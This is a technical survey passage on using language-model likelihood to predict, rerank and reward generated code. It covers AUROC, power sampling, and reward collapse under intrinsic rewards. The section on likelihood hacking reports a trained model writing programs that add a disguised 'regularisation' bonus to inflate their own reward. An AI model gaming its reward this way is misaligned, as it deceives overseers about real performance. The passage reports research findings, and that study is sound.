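The usual measure of separation is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct program outscores every wrong one.

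Suppose three correct programs have average log-likelihoods of −0.05, −0.10 and −0.30, and two wrong programs have −0.20 and −0.40. These programs form six pairs of one correct and one wrong program. The correct program has the higher log-likelihood in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A high AUROC over many problems does not mean that the score is any use for reranking. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and ten for a hard one:

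| Problem | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, each scoring −0.10 | 1, scoring −0.05 |
| Hard | 1, scoring −0.45 | 9, each scoring −0.40 |

The correct program scores higher in 81 of the 100 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Yet the top-scoring program is wrong for both problems, whereas a random choice would be right half the time. The score in this example mostly measures how easy the problem is.

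Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested five models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Each model wrote one answer per problem with greedy decoding. A Python or Java answer counted as correct if it passed all the tests, so a program that worked only on those tests would also count.

One of their scores was length-normalized probability, which is the exponential of the averaged log-likelihood and ranks programs in the same order. Another was the probability of the program's least probable token. These are the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 Python problems from programming competition sites:

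| Model | Problems solved | AUROC of averaged likelihood | AUROC of least probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.580 | 0.762 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.691 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.729 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 0.757 | 0.738 |

Averaged likelihood predicted correctness worst for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that solved the most problems. That model gave about 960 right answers and 95 wrong ones. A tool could flag answers that score below a cutoff, set so that it flags a tenth of the right ones, or 96. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the tool would also flag about 15 wrong answers at an AUROC of 0.58 and about 37 at 0.76. Even at 0.76, it would miss most of the errors, although a flagged answer would be about three times as likely to be wrong as an average one.

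The probability of the least likely token predicted correctness better than the average did in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language, perhaps because averaging hides a single doubtful point. But part of this advantage could come from length. A longer program has more chances to contain an improbable token, and harder problems tend to need longer programs. This effect would help separate solved problems from unsolved ones, but it wouldn't help much in choosing between two programs for the same problem.

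Correctness was harder to predict in the other languages, where averaged likelihood had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64 on the Java problems and 0.53 to 0.68 on the SQL problems. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's strict syntax makes the tokens of a query predictable whether or not the query is right. Scores based on whether several sampled programs do the same thing usually worked better, with a best AUROC of 0.87.

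An earlier study, Sharma and David's *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), found an even weaker relationship. They measured the correlation between the probability of a model's top answer and the share of tests that the answer passed. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. For a version of GPT-3.5 on LiveCodeBench, the correlation was 0.17 on easy problems, 0.11 on medium ones, and 0.09 on hard ones. For the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model, which they tested only on easy problems, it was 0.02. If half the answers were right and the scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.17 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, and 0.02 to about 0.51.

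These correlations are less reliable than they look. The benchmark had 239 easy, 332 medium and 260 hard problems at the time, but the published p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong) are inconsistent with those sample sizes. A correlation of 0.11 over 332 problems should have a p-value of about 0.045, but the paper reports 0.82. Either the real sample was far smaller or one of the printed numbers is wrong. Whole-program probabilities also vary by many orders of magnitude, so if the correlations used them directly, a few short answers could dominate the result.

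Sharma and David also tried to separate GPT-3.5's good answers from its bad ones with a threshold on probability. Only 36.5% of the decisions were correct. Either calling every answer good or calling every answer bad, whichever does better, is right at least half the time, so the threshold did worse than a rule that ignores probability. They chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other, and it evidently did not carry over.

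AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration also requires the scores to match how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Likelihood is not calibrated by itself. Program A is correct, but its probability as a whole string is 0.000045. Length normalization raises that to 0.78, but it gives 0.93 to C, the table of cases, and 0.99 to D, the recited solution.

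A developer can rescale likelihoods against past results until they are reasonably calibrated. Bouchard and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Spiess and colleagues that, for code, confidence computed from token probabilities is better calibrated than confidence stated in the model's output. Calibration helps a developer decide whether to trust an answer, but rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change which program reranking selects.

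### Picking one program from several

One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the odd numbers in a list that are in even positions. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. The correct one is a single dense line that checks both the position and the value. The wrong one is a plain loop that starts at position 1 and takes every second number, so it adds up the odd numbers in odd positions. CodeLlama 7B gave the wrong program the higher probability. The task is generally hard for models, and Chen and colleagues report that a single sample from their 12-billion-parameter Codex had only a 0.17 probability of solving it.

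Over a whole benchmark, choosing the sample with the highest average likelihood usually helps. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample. When they drew 100 samples and kept the one with the highest average log-likelihood, it solved 44.5%. Selecting with the benchmark's own tests instead raised this to 77.5%. Selecting by likelihood therefore achieved about 17% of the improvement available from perfect selection.

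Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 25 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.4. They had already removed empty, trivial and highly repetitive programs, as well as programs that crashed, so the results show how likelihood performs after the simplest failures are gone. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on HumanEval and on Spider, a benchmark of SQL queries:

| Benchmark | Model | Random choice | Highest sum | Highest average |
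|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Codex | 49.2 | 45.1 | 60.2 |
| HumanEval | InCoder | 16.0 | 20.1 | 19.2 |
| HumanEval | CodeGen | 32.2 | 33.5 | 38.5 |
| Spider | Codex | 65.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 |
| Spider | InCoder | 29.4 | 38.9 | 38.2 |
| Spider | CodeGen | 25.6 | 33.7 | 31.1 |

Averaging beat a random choice for all three models on all five benchmarks that measured correctness, but the median gain was only 2.6 points. The well-known 11-point gain for Codex on HumanEval was the largest. Summing beat a random choice in 13 of these 15 combinations and beat averaging in eight, including all three models on Spider. Neither way of handling length is better in general, even after filtering.

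Without the step that removes crashing programs, the Codex results on HumanEval fell to 44.0% for a random choice, 38.7% for the sum and 56.5% for the average. The average still scored highest, so its lead did not depend on that step.

The Spider results also show that an experiment on single answers can be a poor guide to reranking. In some of Bouchard and colleagues' tests, likelihood was close to useless for telling right SQL answers from wrong ones, but on Spider, using it to choose among several queries for the same question raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The comparison is loose because the models and SQL tasks differed.

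Results for newer models are mixed. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) drew 32 complete answers per HumanEval problem and kept the one with the highest log-likelihood. For the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, this solved 60.9% of the problems, compared with 32.9% for a single ordinary sample.

A fairer comparison is with a single low-temperature sample, which also favours probable text and takes far less compute. With Qwen2.5-7B, such a sample already solved 52.4% of the problems. For three mathematics models, the likeliest of 32 answers scored within two percentage points of a single low-temperature sample. On a benchmark as small as HumanEval, two points is about three problems.

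Yang and colleagues, who studied the hardware description language Verilog, obtained worse results. They drew ten programs per problem at a temperature of 1 and chose the one with the highest averaged log-likelihood. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, that program was correct less often than the model's single greedy answer. On the larger benchmark, the six models whose probabilities were available averaged 35.5% with reranking and 41.8% with greedy decoding. (The paper's own comparison figure of 53.99% also includes three stronger commercial models.)

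The experiment shows that sampling ten programs and reranking them by likelihood can be worse than taking one greedy answer. Greedy decoding is a demanding baseline because it also follows the model's probabilities, and sampling at temperature 1 produces many poor programs. Without results for a random choice among the ten, the experiment cannot show that likelihood was a poor way to choose among them.

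### Power sampling

A more ambitious method uses likelihood while the model is still writing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete answer to a power *α* and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

They used *α* = 4, so a program that is twice as probable as another under the original model becomes 16 times as probable under the power distribution. The formula doesn't use tests or correct answers, and the model needs no further training.

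Sampling at temperature 1/*α* does something similar, but one token at a time. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has to work out 2 + 2. It starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. A guess is right 55% of the time and a plan 95%.

Low-temperature sampling with *α* = 4 compares only the first-step probabilities, 0.6 for guessing and 0.4 for planning, so the chance of planning falls to 16.5%. But the most probable complete answer is a plan followed by the right result, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, compared with 0.33 for a correct guess. Under the power distribution, the chance of planning rises to 55%.

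The difficulty is that nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two of them. Their sampler writes a block of up to 192 tokens at a low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version *y′* or the old version *y*. The probability of keeping the new one is

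$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y' \mid x)^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where *q*(*y′* | *y*) is the probability of producing *y′* by rewriting *y*. The sampler repeats this ten times and then adds the next block. On mathematics problems, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as writing a single answer.

Ji and colleagues replaced the rewriting with a look ahead. Their method tries several continuations from each promising next step and favours steps that lead to probable text, which made it up to about ten times as fast. The table combines the HumanEval results from both papers, as percentages of problems solved:

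| Model | Ordinary sample | Low temperature | Likeliest of 32 | Power sampling, Karan and Du | Power sampling, Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | – | 73.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 41.5 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 52.4 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 54.9 |

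These gains are large for a method that uses only likelihood, and they are strong evidence that likelihood carries some information about correctness. For the three models that Karan and Du tested, low temperature alone accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement over an ordinary sample, and the remaining improvement is 6 to 15 points. The gains were much smaller for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

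On HumanEval, power sampling also beat versions of Karan and Du's three models that had received such training. That comparison favors power sampling, because the training used mathematics rather than code. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the trained versions of the two Qwen models scored higher than power sampling.

Putting more weight on likelihood does not always improve accuracy. Karan and Du note that choosing the most probable answer is not necessarily best for reasoning, and they got their highest MATH500 accuracy at an intermediate value, *α* = 4. Ji and colleagues found that values of 4 or 5 worked better than 8.

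### What explains the gains

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, accept that power sampling methods improve accuracy but dispute the reason. They argue that with a realistic amount of computation, the samplers never get close to the power distribution. Karan and Du's sampler, for example, keeps new versions almost entirely because they are more probable, so it behaves like a search for high likelihood.

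Power-SMC, another sampler from 2026, builds many answers in parallel and regularly copies the promising partial ones. In one run with 64 answers, the final answers came from only six distinct beginnings.

If selection explains the gains, a cruder form of selection should produce them too. Talwar and colleagues ran 16 low-temperature samples side by side and, every 64 tokens, kept the four with the highest log-likelihood and copied them. They also built a method called Power-RLOO, which trains the model itself to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do. These are the percentages of MATH500 problems solved:

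| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-temperature sample | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Several samples, highest sum | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Several samples, highest average | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keeping the likeliest every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Power-RLOO | No result | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Crude selection scored within about a point of Power-SMC for every model. Matching the power distribution more closely helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also rose from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It did little for Phi-3.5-mini, which gained two points on MATH500 and none on GPQA.

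With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, Power-RLOO produced answers too short to give a usable result. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to total probability favouring short text, and say the other methods avoid the problem because they do not reach the power distribution. The Instruct version seems to have avoided it because models trained on conversations have a stronger tendency to write answers of a sensible length.

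The critique leaves the question open for code, since neither of its benchmarks involves programming. On HumanEval, Ji and colleagues' sampler beat the likeliest of 32 finished answers by 4 to 15 points, so choosing among complete programs does not reproduce the whole gain. Selecting partial programs every 64 tokens might reproduce it, but neither paper tried that on code. In any case, the critique undermines a theory about why the method works more than it undermines likelihood itself. If searching for high likelihood improves accuracy, that is still evidence that likelihood carries information about correctness.

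### Why the same score can help and fail

The collapse into short answers is a stronger form of the bias that favours program B. With the earlier illustrative figures, an ordinary sample is about twenty times as likely to be one of the 10,000 versions of program A as to be B. Raising every probability to the fourth power makes B about six million times as likely as all the versions of A together, so a sampler that exactly reached the power distribution would almost always return B.

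Low-temperature sampling from the same model can strongly favour A. Suppose that all versions of A start with `for`, which has a probability of 0.78 as the first token, and that `return` has a probability of 0.10. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power favours `for` by about 3,700 to 1. Karan and Du's sampler uses low-temperature sampling to propose new versions, so in this example it would hardly ever propose B and would avoid the failure that the score would otherwise cause.

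Ordinary reranking depends on its candidates in the same way. Suppose that, in a pool of real attempts at the task, the most likely program is correct 70% of the time and a randomly chosen one 50% of the time. Suppose also that a degenerate program always ranks first if the pool contains one. With 25 samples, choosing by likelihood beats choosing at random if fewer than about 1.3% of the model's samples are degenerate. With 100 samples, the limit is about 0.3%. A competent model, or a filter like Zhang and colleagues', can keep the rate below these limits, so that reranking mostly compares real attempts.

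Among real attempts, emphasising likelihood raises the probability of whichever option the model already rated more likely. In the earlier example, `<=` (program A) had a probability of 0.8 and `<` (program D) had 0.2. Raising both to the fourth power and renormalising increases the chance of the right sign from 80% to 99.6%. If the model is less sensitive to the wording and gives `<=` only 0.4 and `<` 0.6, the same step lowers that chance from 40% to about 16%.

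A method like this can therefore raise the average benchmark score by making the model almost certain to write the right program on many problems where it was already moderately likely to. It can also make the model's usual mistakes more frequent, and the twenty tests in the running example would not reveal them.

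## What happens when a model is trained to raise likelihood

Training a model with a likelihood reward changes which programs it writes, so a rare output can become common if it scores well. Reranking, by contrast, can only return a program the model has already written.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the answers with above-average scores more probable. The updated model then writes the next round of answers. An intrinsic reward scores answers using the model's own probabilities or the agreement among its answers, without using a correct answer.

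Rare degenerate programs are a much bigger problem in training than in reranking. If a model writes a one-line constant program once in 10,000 attempts, few reranking pools contain one. But a training run with 64 problems per step and 16 answers per problem produces 102,400 answers in 100 steps, and about ten of them would be constant programs. If the reward is the summed log-likelihood, each of those ten probably gets the highest score for its problem, and the update makes such programs more common.

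*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding a model for confident output improved its reasoning without using reference answers. Later experiments with longer training had worse results.

### What a log-likelihood reward aims for

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π<sub>0</sub> for the starting model's distribution over answers, π for the trained model's, and *r* for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

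$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this problem with a Lagrange multiplier *λ*, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y* | *x*) to zero gives

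$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π shows that the best policy multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reward is the summed log-likelihood under the starting model, *r* = log π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*), the exponential becomes another power of the same probability:

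$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

This is the power distribution, which power sampling is meant to reach without training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) and Talwar and colleagues derive the same result.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The best policy depends on the penalty as follows:

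| Penalty *β* | Power | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

As with power sampling, the first answer becomes more likely whether it is right or wrong. If it is right on 70 of 100 such problems, training with *β* = 0.1 raises average accuracy from 54% to about 70%, but on the other 30 problems the chance of a right answer falls from 40% to 1.1%.

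For whole programs, the length bias returns. With the earlier illustrative figures, program B becomes more probable than all 10,000 versions of program A combined once *β* falls below about 2. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the most probable string.

Many experiments compute the reward from the model being trained, so the reward changes as the model does. With a log-likelihood reward and no penalty, the average reward for the two-answer problem is *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability of the first answer. Its slope is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so training pushes *p* up if it is above one half and down if it is below. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when *p* is 0 or 1, so a model that always writes the same text gets this maximum, whatever the text is.

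### Early gains and two kinds of collapse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five intrinsic rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and testing it on competition mathematics. The default runs had no KL penalty.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Ever shorter answers |
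| Trajectory-level entropy | A high averaged log-likelihood | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Majority voting | The most common final answer | Slow decline |

At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

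The product of token probabilities ranks answers in the same order as the summed log-likelihood, so the two failures match the biases found in ranking programs. The sum favours short text, and the average favours repetitive text. These answers were solutions to mathematics problems rather than programs, which is good evidence that the biases belong to the scores themselves.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested the cause of the length collapse more directly, again on mathematics. Their reward was the summed log-likelihood under a frozen copy of the starting model. In one version of the training, the end marker no longer stopped the calculation, so every answer had the same number of scored tokens. They still cut answers off at the end marker when testing accuracy. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500:

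| Training reward | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood, variable length | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Summed log-likelihood, fixed length | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct answers, variable length | 66.8% | 66.9% |

Removing the advantage of short answers prevented most of the collapse. The fixed-length version still did worse than training on correct answers, so the likelihood reward had at least one weakness besides favoring short answers.

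Poor optimisation does not explain the collapse either. When Mittal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model the same way, the reward rose throughout, while accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. They argue that searching for likely answers without training helps mainly because limited computation keeps the search from fully optimising its objective. Such searches improved the results of their two 3-billion-parameter models, but with the 4-billion-parameter model they did worse than ordinary sampling on harder problems.

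### The same experiment on code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, ran a similar comparison on 6,753 competitive programming problems. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before the program. They tested three of the intrinsic rewards above and a fourth, probability disparity, which measures the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens. As a reference point, they trained the model on test results.

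On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on test results reached 15.4% at step 100. The model trained on token-level entropy reached 16.6% at step 30, and the one trained on averaged log-likelihood reached 15.1% at step 50, but both then declined. The model trained on self-certainty did worst of the four, falling to 9.3% by step 200.

Under all four intrinsic rewards, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Training on test results left the average at about 5,300 tokens. Under the intrinsic rewards, answers also became more repetitive, and words associated with reasoning became less frequent.

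Answers shrank even though averaging per token should remove the direct advantage of short answers. A plausible explanation is that reasoning contains many hard-to-predict tokens, such as those that start a new line of thought, and leaving them out raises the average.

Averaged log-likelihood could also push the model in the opposite direction. Jin and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem and, in one run, added a KL penalty of *β* = 0.005:

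| Answers per problem | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.6% | 14.1% | 1,340 |
| 12 | 15.1% | 12.5% | 1,080 |
| 16 | 15.1% | 13.9% | about 8,000 |
| 16, with KL penalty | 15.3% | 14.2% | about 1,170 |

In the third run, the model eventually wrote degenerate text almost up to the 8,192-token limit. The paper's main results report short answers for what appears to be the same setting, so either small differences between runs determine whether answers become long or short, or one of the runs is mislabeled. The accuracy differences in the table are also small, and one percentage point is only about three of the 279 test problems.

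Differences between the rewards were clearer with three updates per batch instead of one. Training on test results finished at 17.7%, although that run also changed another setting. With token-level entropy as the reward, the score fell from 13.9% to 8.3%, and with averaged log-likelihood it fell from 13.9% to 13.2%.

Jin and colleagues also compared how models scored correct and incorrect programs after training. All four intrinsic rewards raised the model's confidence in both, which narrowed the gap between their scores. The scores from a model trained this way would therefore be less useful for reranking than those from a model trained on test results.

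A short period of intrinsic training neither helped the model nor did lasting harm. After 50 steps on the self-certainty reward and then 40 on test results, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as when it trained on test results from the start. After 105 steps on self-certainty, the same 40 steps on test results brought it to only 12.0%.

The collapse also occurred in Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, where answers became shorter, though less uniformly in Qwen3-4B. However, the study measured the reasoning and the program together and did not count constant programs or tables of test cases. It confirms that likelihood rewards can ruin a code model, but not that the model learned to write anything like program B or C.

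Majority voting is harder to apply to code, because two correct programs can have completely different text. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) instead runs the sampled programs on the same inputs and scores them by how well their outputs match. Since programs can agree on a wrong answer, the method only lowers the probability of the programs with the least agreement and does not directly reward those with the most. Agreement would hardly separate programs A and D, which give the same answer on almost any random list.

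### Single problems and small datasets

To see whether intrinsic training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems. They used averaged log-likelihood as the reward, with eight answers per update and 100 passes over each problem. They then checked whether the model's greedy answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

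Only three of the 25 answers changed in correctness. Two became right and one became wrong. For the other 22 problems, the model became more certain of an answer that was already right or wrong. The outcome mostly depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was correct, and that sample can be correct when the greedy answer is wrong, or vice versa.

Training on majority votes can strengthen even a weak preference. On each of four problems, the most common answer grew from between 7% and 15% of the samples to more than 98% after 50 steps.

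He et al. trained with majority voting on problem sets of different sizes, each for 600 steps. Training collapsed with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. The KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to those particular problems without changing its general behaviour much.

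They also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong. The model became more certain of these wrong answers, yet it still improved on two sets of competition problems, so the improvement must have come from something other than learning the right answers. It may have come from better formatting, which He and colleagues cite as one explanation for early gains in general.

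The safety of training on a small set of mathematics problems may not carry over to code. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the decline was slower, but rewarding self-certainty still reduced accuracy on those problems from 16% to 10%. This does not contradict the mathematics result, because they trained on more than the 128 problems that proved safe there and did not use majority voting as a reward.

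### Rewarding the likelihood of a known answer

Likelihood is a much safer reward when someone else has fixed the text to score. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained models to write reasoning *z* that makes a known reference answer *a\** more probable:

$$r(x,z) = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The model cannot raise this reward by giving a shorter or more repetitive answer, because *a\** is fixed. Suppose the reference answer is program A, which uses the comparison sign `<=`. That sign contributes −0.22 to the reward if the model's reasoning leads it to give `<=` a probability of 0.8, and −1.61 if the probability is 0.2. Training therefore favours the right sign even if the model initially gave the wrong one a higher probability.

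Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested several versions of this reward on short mathematics answers, written proofs and general instructions. Log-probability was the only one that worked well in every setting. It matched or beat the usual reward for correct answers on the short answers. For long answers, it matched ordinary training on the reference text.

Plain probability gave no useful signal on long answers because it was too close to zero. For example, a 400-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.25 per token has a probability of about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. Its logarithm is −100, which a training method can easily compare with −90 or −110.

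The log-probability reward also made the reasoning shorter at first. The reasoning later recovered its length for short mathematics answers but stayed very short for long answers, so there the model was mostly learning to predict the reference text. Holding the answer fixed therefore does not stop the reasoning from collapsing.

None of these tests involved code. With code, the reward would apply to one particular reference program and give no direct credit to other programs in the same behaviour class. The reference would also have to be right. If the reference for the variant were program D, training would push the model towards D.

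### Likelihood hacking

*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward based on a different kind of likelihood. A probabilistic program describes how data might arise, for example as flips of a biased coin, and assigns a probability to the observed data. The reward was the logarithm of that probability. It measured how well the program explained the data, whereas the likelihoods discussed so far measure how predictable a program's text is.

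Karwowski and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such programs for three coin flips. Three flips have eight possible outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to one, so a valid program cannot receive a reward above zero. Some of the generated programs received rewards between 7 and 20, the maximum the researchers allowed. A reward of 7 corresponds to an impossible probability of about 1,100.

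The programs raised their own scores by adding an arbitrary bonus, sometimes under a harmless-sounding name such as "regularisation". In both training runs, a check at step 5 found that one of eight sampled programs had probabilities that did not add up to one. These exploits were still uncommon when the runs ended after 29 and 28 steps. Only 64 of 17,522 working programs in the first run and 42 of 17,042 in the second had earned a reward above zero. The instructions listed the function that adds the bonus as permitted, which made the exploit easier to find.

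In likelihood hacking, the generated program calculates its own reward, so it could earn the maximum of 20 even if the language model gave its text a very low probability. This exploit does not apply to the language model's log-likelihood for the program's text, because that is never above zero.

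## Which added checks repair which failure

A tool that ranks programs by likelihood can add other checks without retraining the model. The least demanding checks inspect a program's text, others need more passes through the model, and the most demanding run every candidate. Only running the candidates on well-chosen new inputs can expose all three wrong programs in the running example (B, C and D).

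### Filters for degenerate programs

Before ranking, Zhang and colleagues dropped programs that were empty or contained only `return` or `pass`. They also dropped programs that the compression tool zlib could shrink more than fourfold, a limit they chose to match their planted program of fifty print lines. They removed comments and printed messages so that a program could not score well by repeating the task description. These steps need almost no computation.

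With Codex on HumanEval, the filters raised the summed score's accuracy from 38.1% to 45.1% and the averaged score's from 59.7% to 60.2%. On a cleaned-up version of MBPP, they raised the summed score's accuracy from 55.3% to 59.8% and the averaged score's from 60.0% to 60.5%. The filters mattered more for the averaged score on Bash commands, where extreme repetition was more common. Even after filtering, the summed score was less accurate on HumanEval than a random choice, so the degenerate programs that the filters removed were not its only problem.

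The filters may well miss program B, which returns `True` instead of nothing. A rule that rejects any function whose body is a single `return` statement would catch B, but it would also reject correct one-line solutions such as `return len(set(string.lower()))`. A rule against returning a constant is safer, but it would still miss the counterfeit program that loops over `zip(s, s)`.

Program C could also escape detection. Each of its cases is about 90 characters long, and zlib can replace the repeated wording with short references but must still store the numbers. If zlib needs 100 bytes for the header and first case and 22 for each further case, C would shrink from about 1,880 bytes to 520, a factor of 3.6. At these sizes, a table would need about a hundred cases to reach the fourfold limit.

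Program D is an ordinary program of ordinary length, so none of these filters affects it.

### Scoring the description given the program

To compute the Reviewer score, a tool puts the program first in the prompt, adds an instruction to write a description of it, and measures how probable the original task description is as the continuation. This takes one more pass through the model per candidate. Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the Reviewer score by the usual likelihood, which means adding the logarithms:

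$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x \mid y)$$

For the averaged version, they divided each term by the length of the text it scores.

Bayes' rule shows why this helps against generic programs. It gives

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x)$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of the program without any description. Substituting this into the combined score gives

$$2\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p(y)\right] + \log p(x)$$

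The last term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The combined score therefore ranks programs by their log-likelihood given the description minus half their log-likelihood without it. A program that would suit any prompt has a high *p*(*y*), so it loses most of its advantage. The difference log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*) is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the program, which measures how much more probable each makes the other.

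In the table below, the log-likelihoods without a description are invented, and the description has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40 by itself:

| Program | Without description | With description | Reviewer score (log) | Combined sum | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (general) | −25 | −10 | −25 | −35 | −1.50 |
| B (constant) | −4.3 | −3.8 | −39.5 | −43.3 | −3.24 |
| C (table of cases) | −30 | −29 | −39 | −68 | −2.02 |

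The description makes A much easier to predict but hardly changes B or C, so A comes first by both measures.

D is harder to demote because it fits almost the whole description. In the recitation example, its summed log-likelihood was 4.6 higher than A's. Suppose the model gives the phrase "at most" in the description a probability of 0.5 after A and 0.05 after D. A's Reviewer score would then be only 2.3 higher than D's, so D would still rank above A.

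A real model's probabilities in the two directions need not satisfy Bayes' rule exactly. Zhang and colleagues also computed the expression in square brackets directly, estimating *p*(*y*) by deleting the description from the prompt. If Bayes' rule had held exactly, the ranking would have been the same, but accuracy on HumanEval was 55.3% instead of 56.7%.

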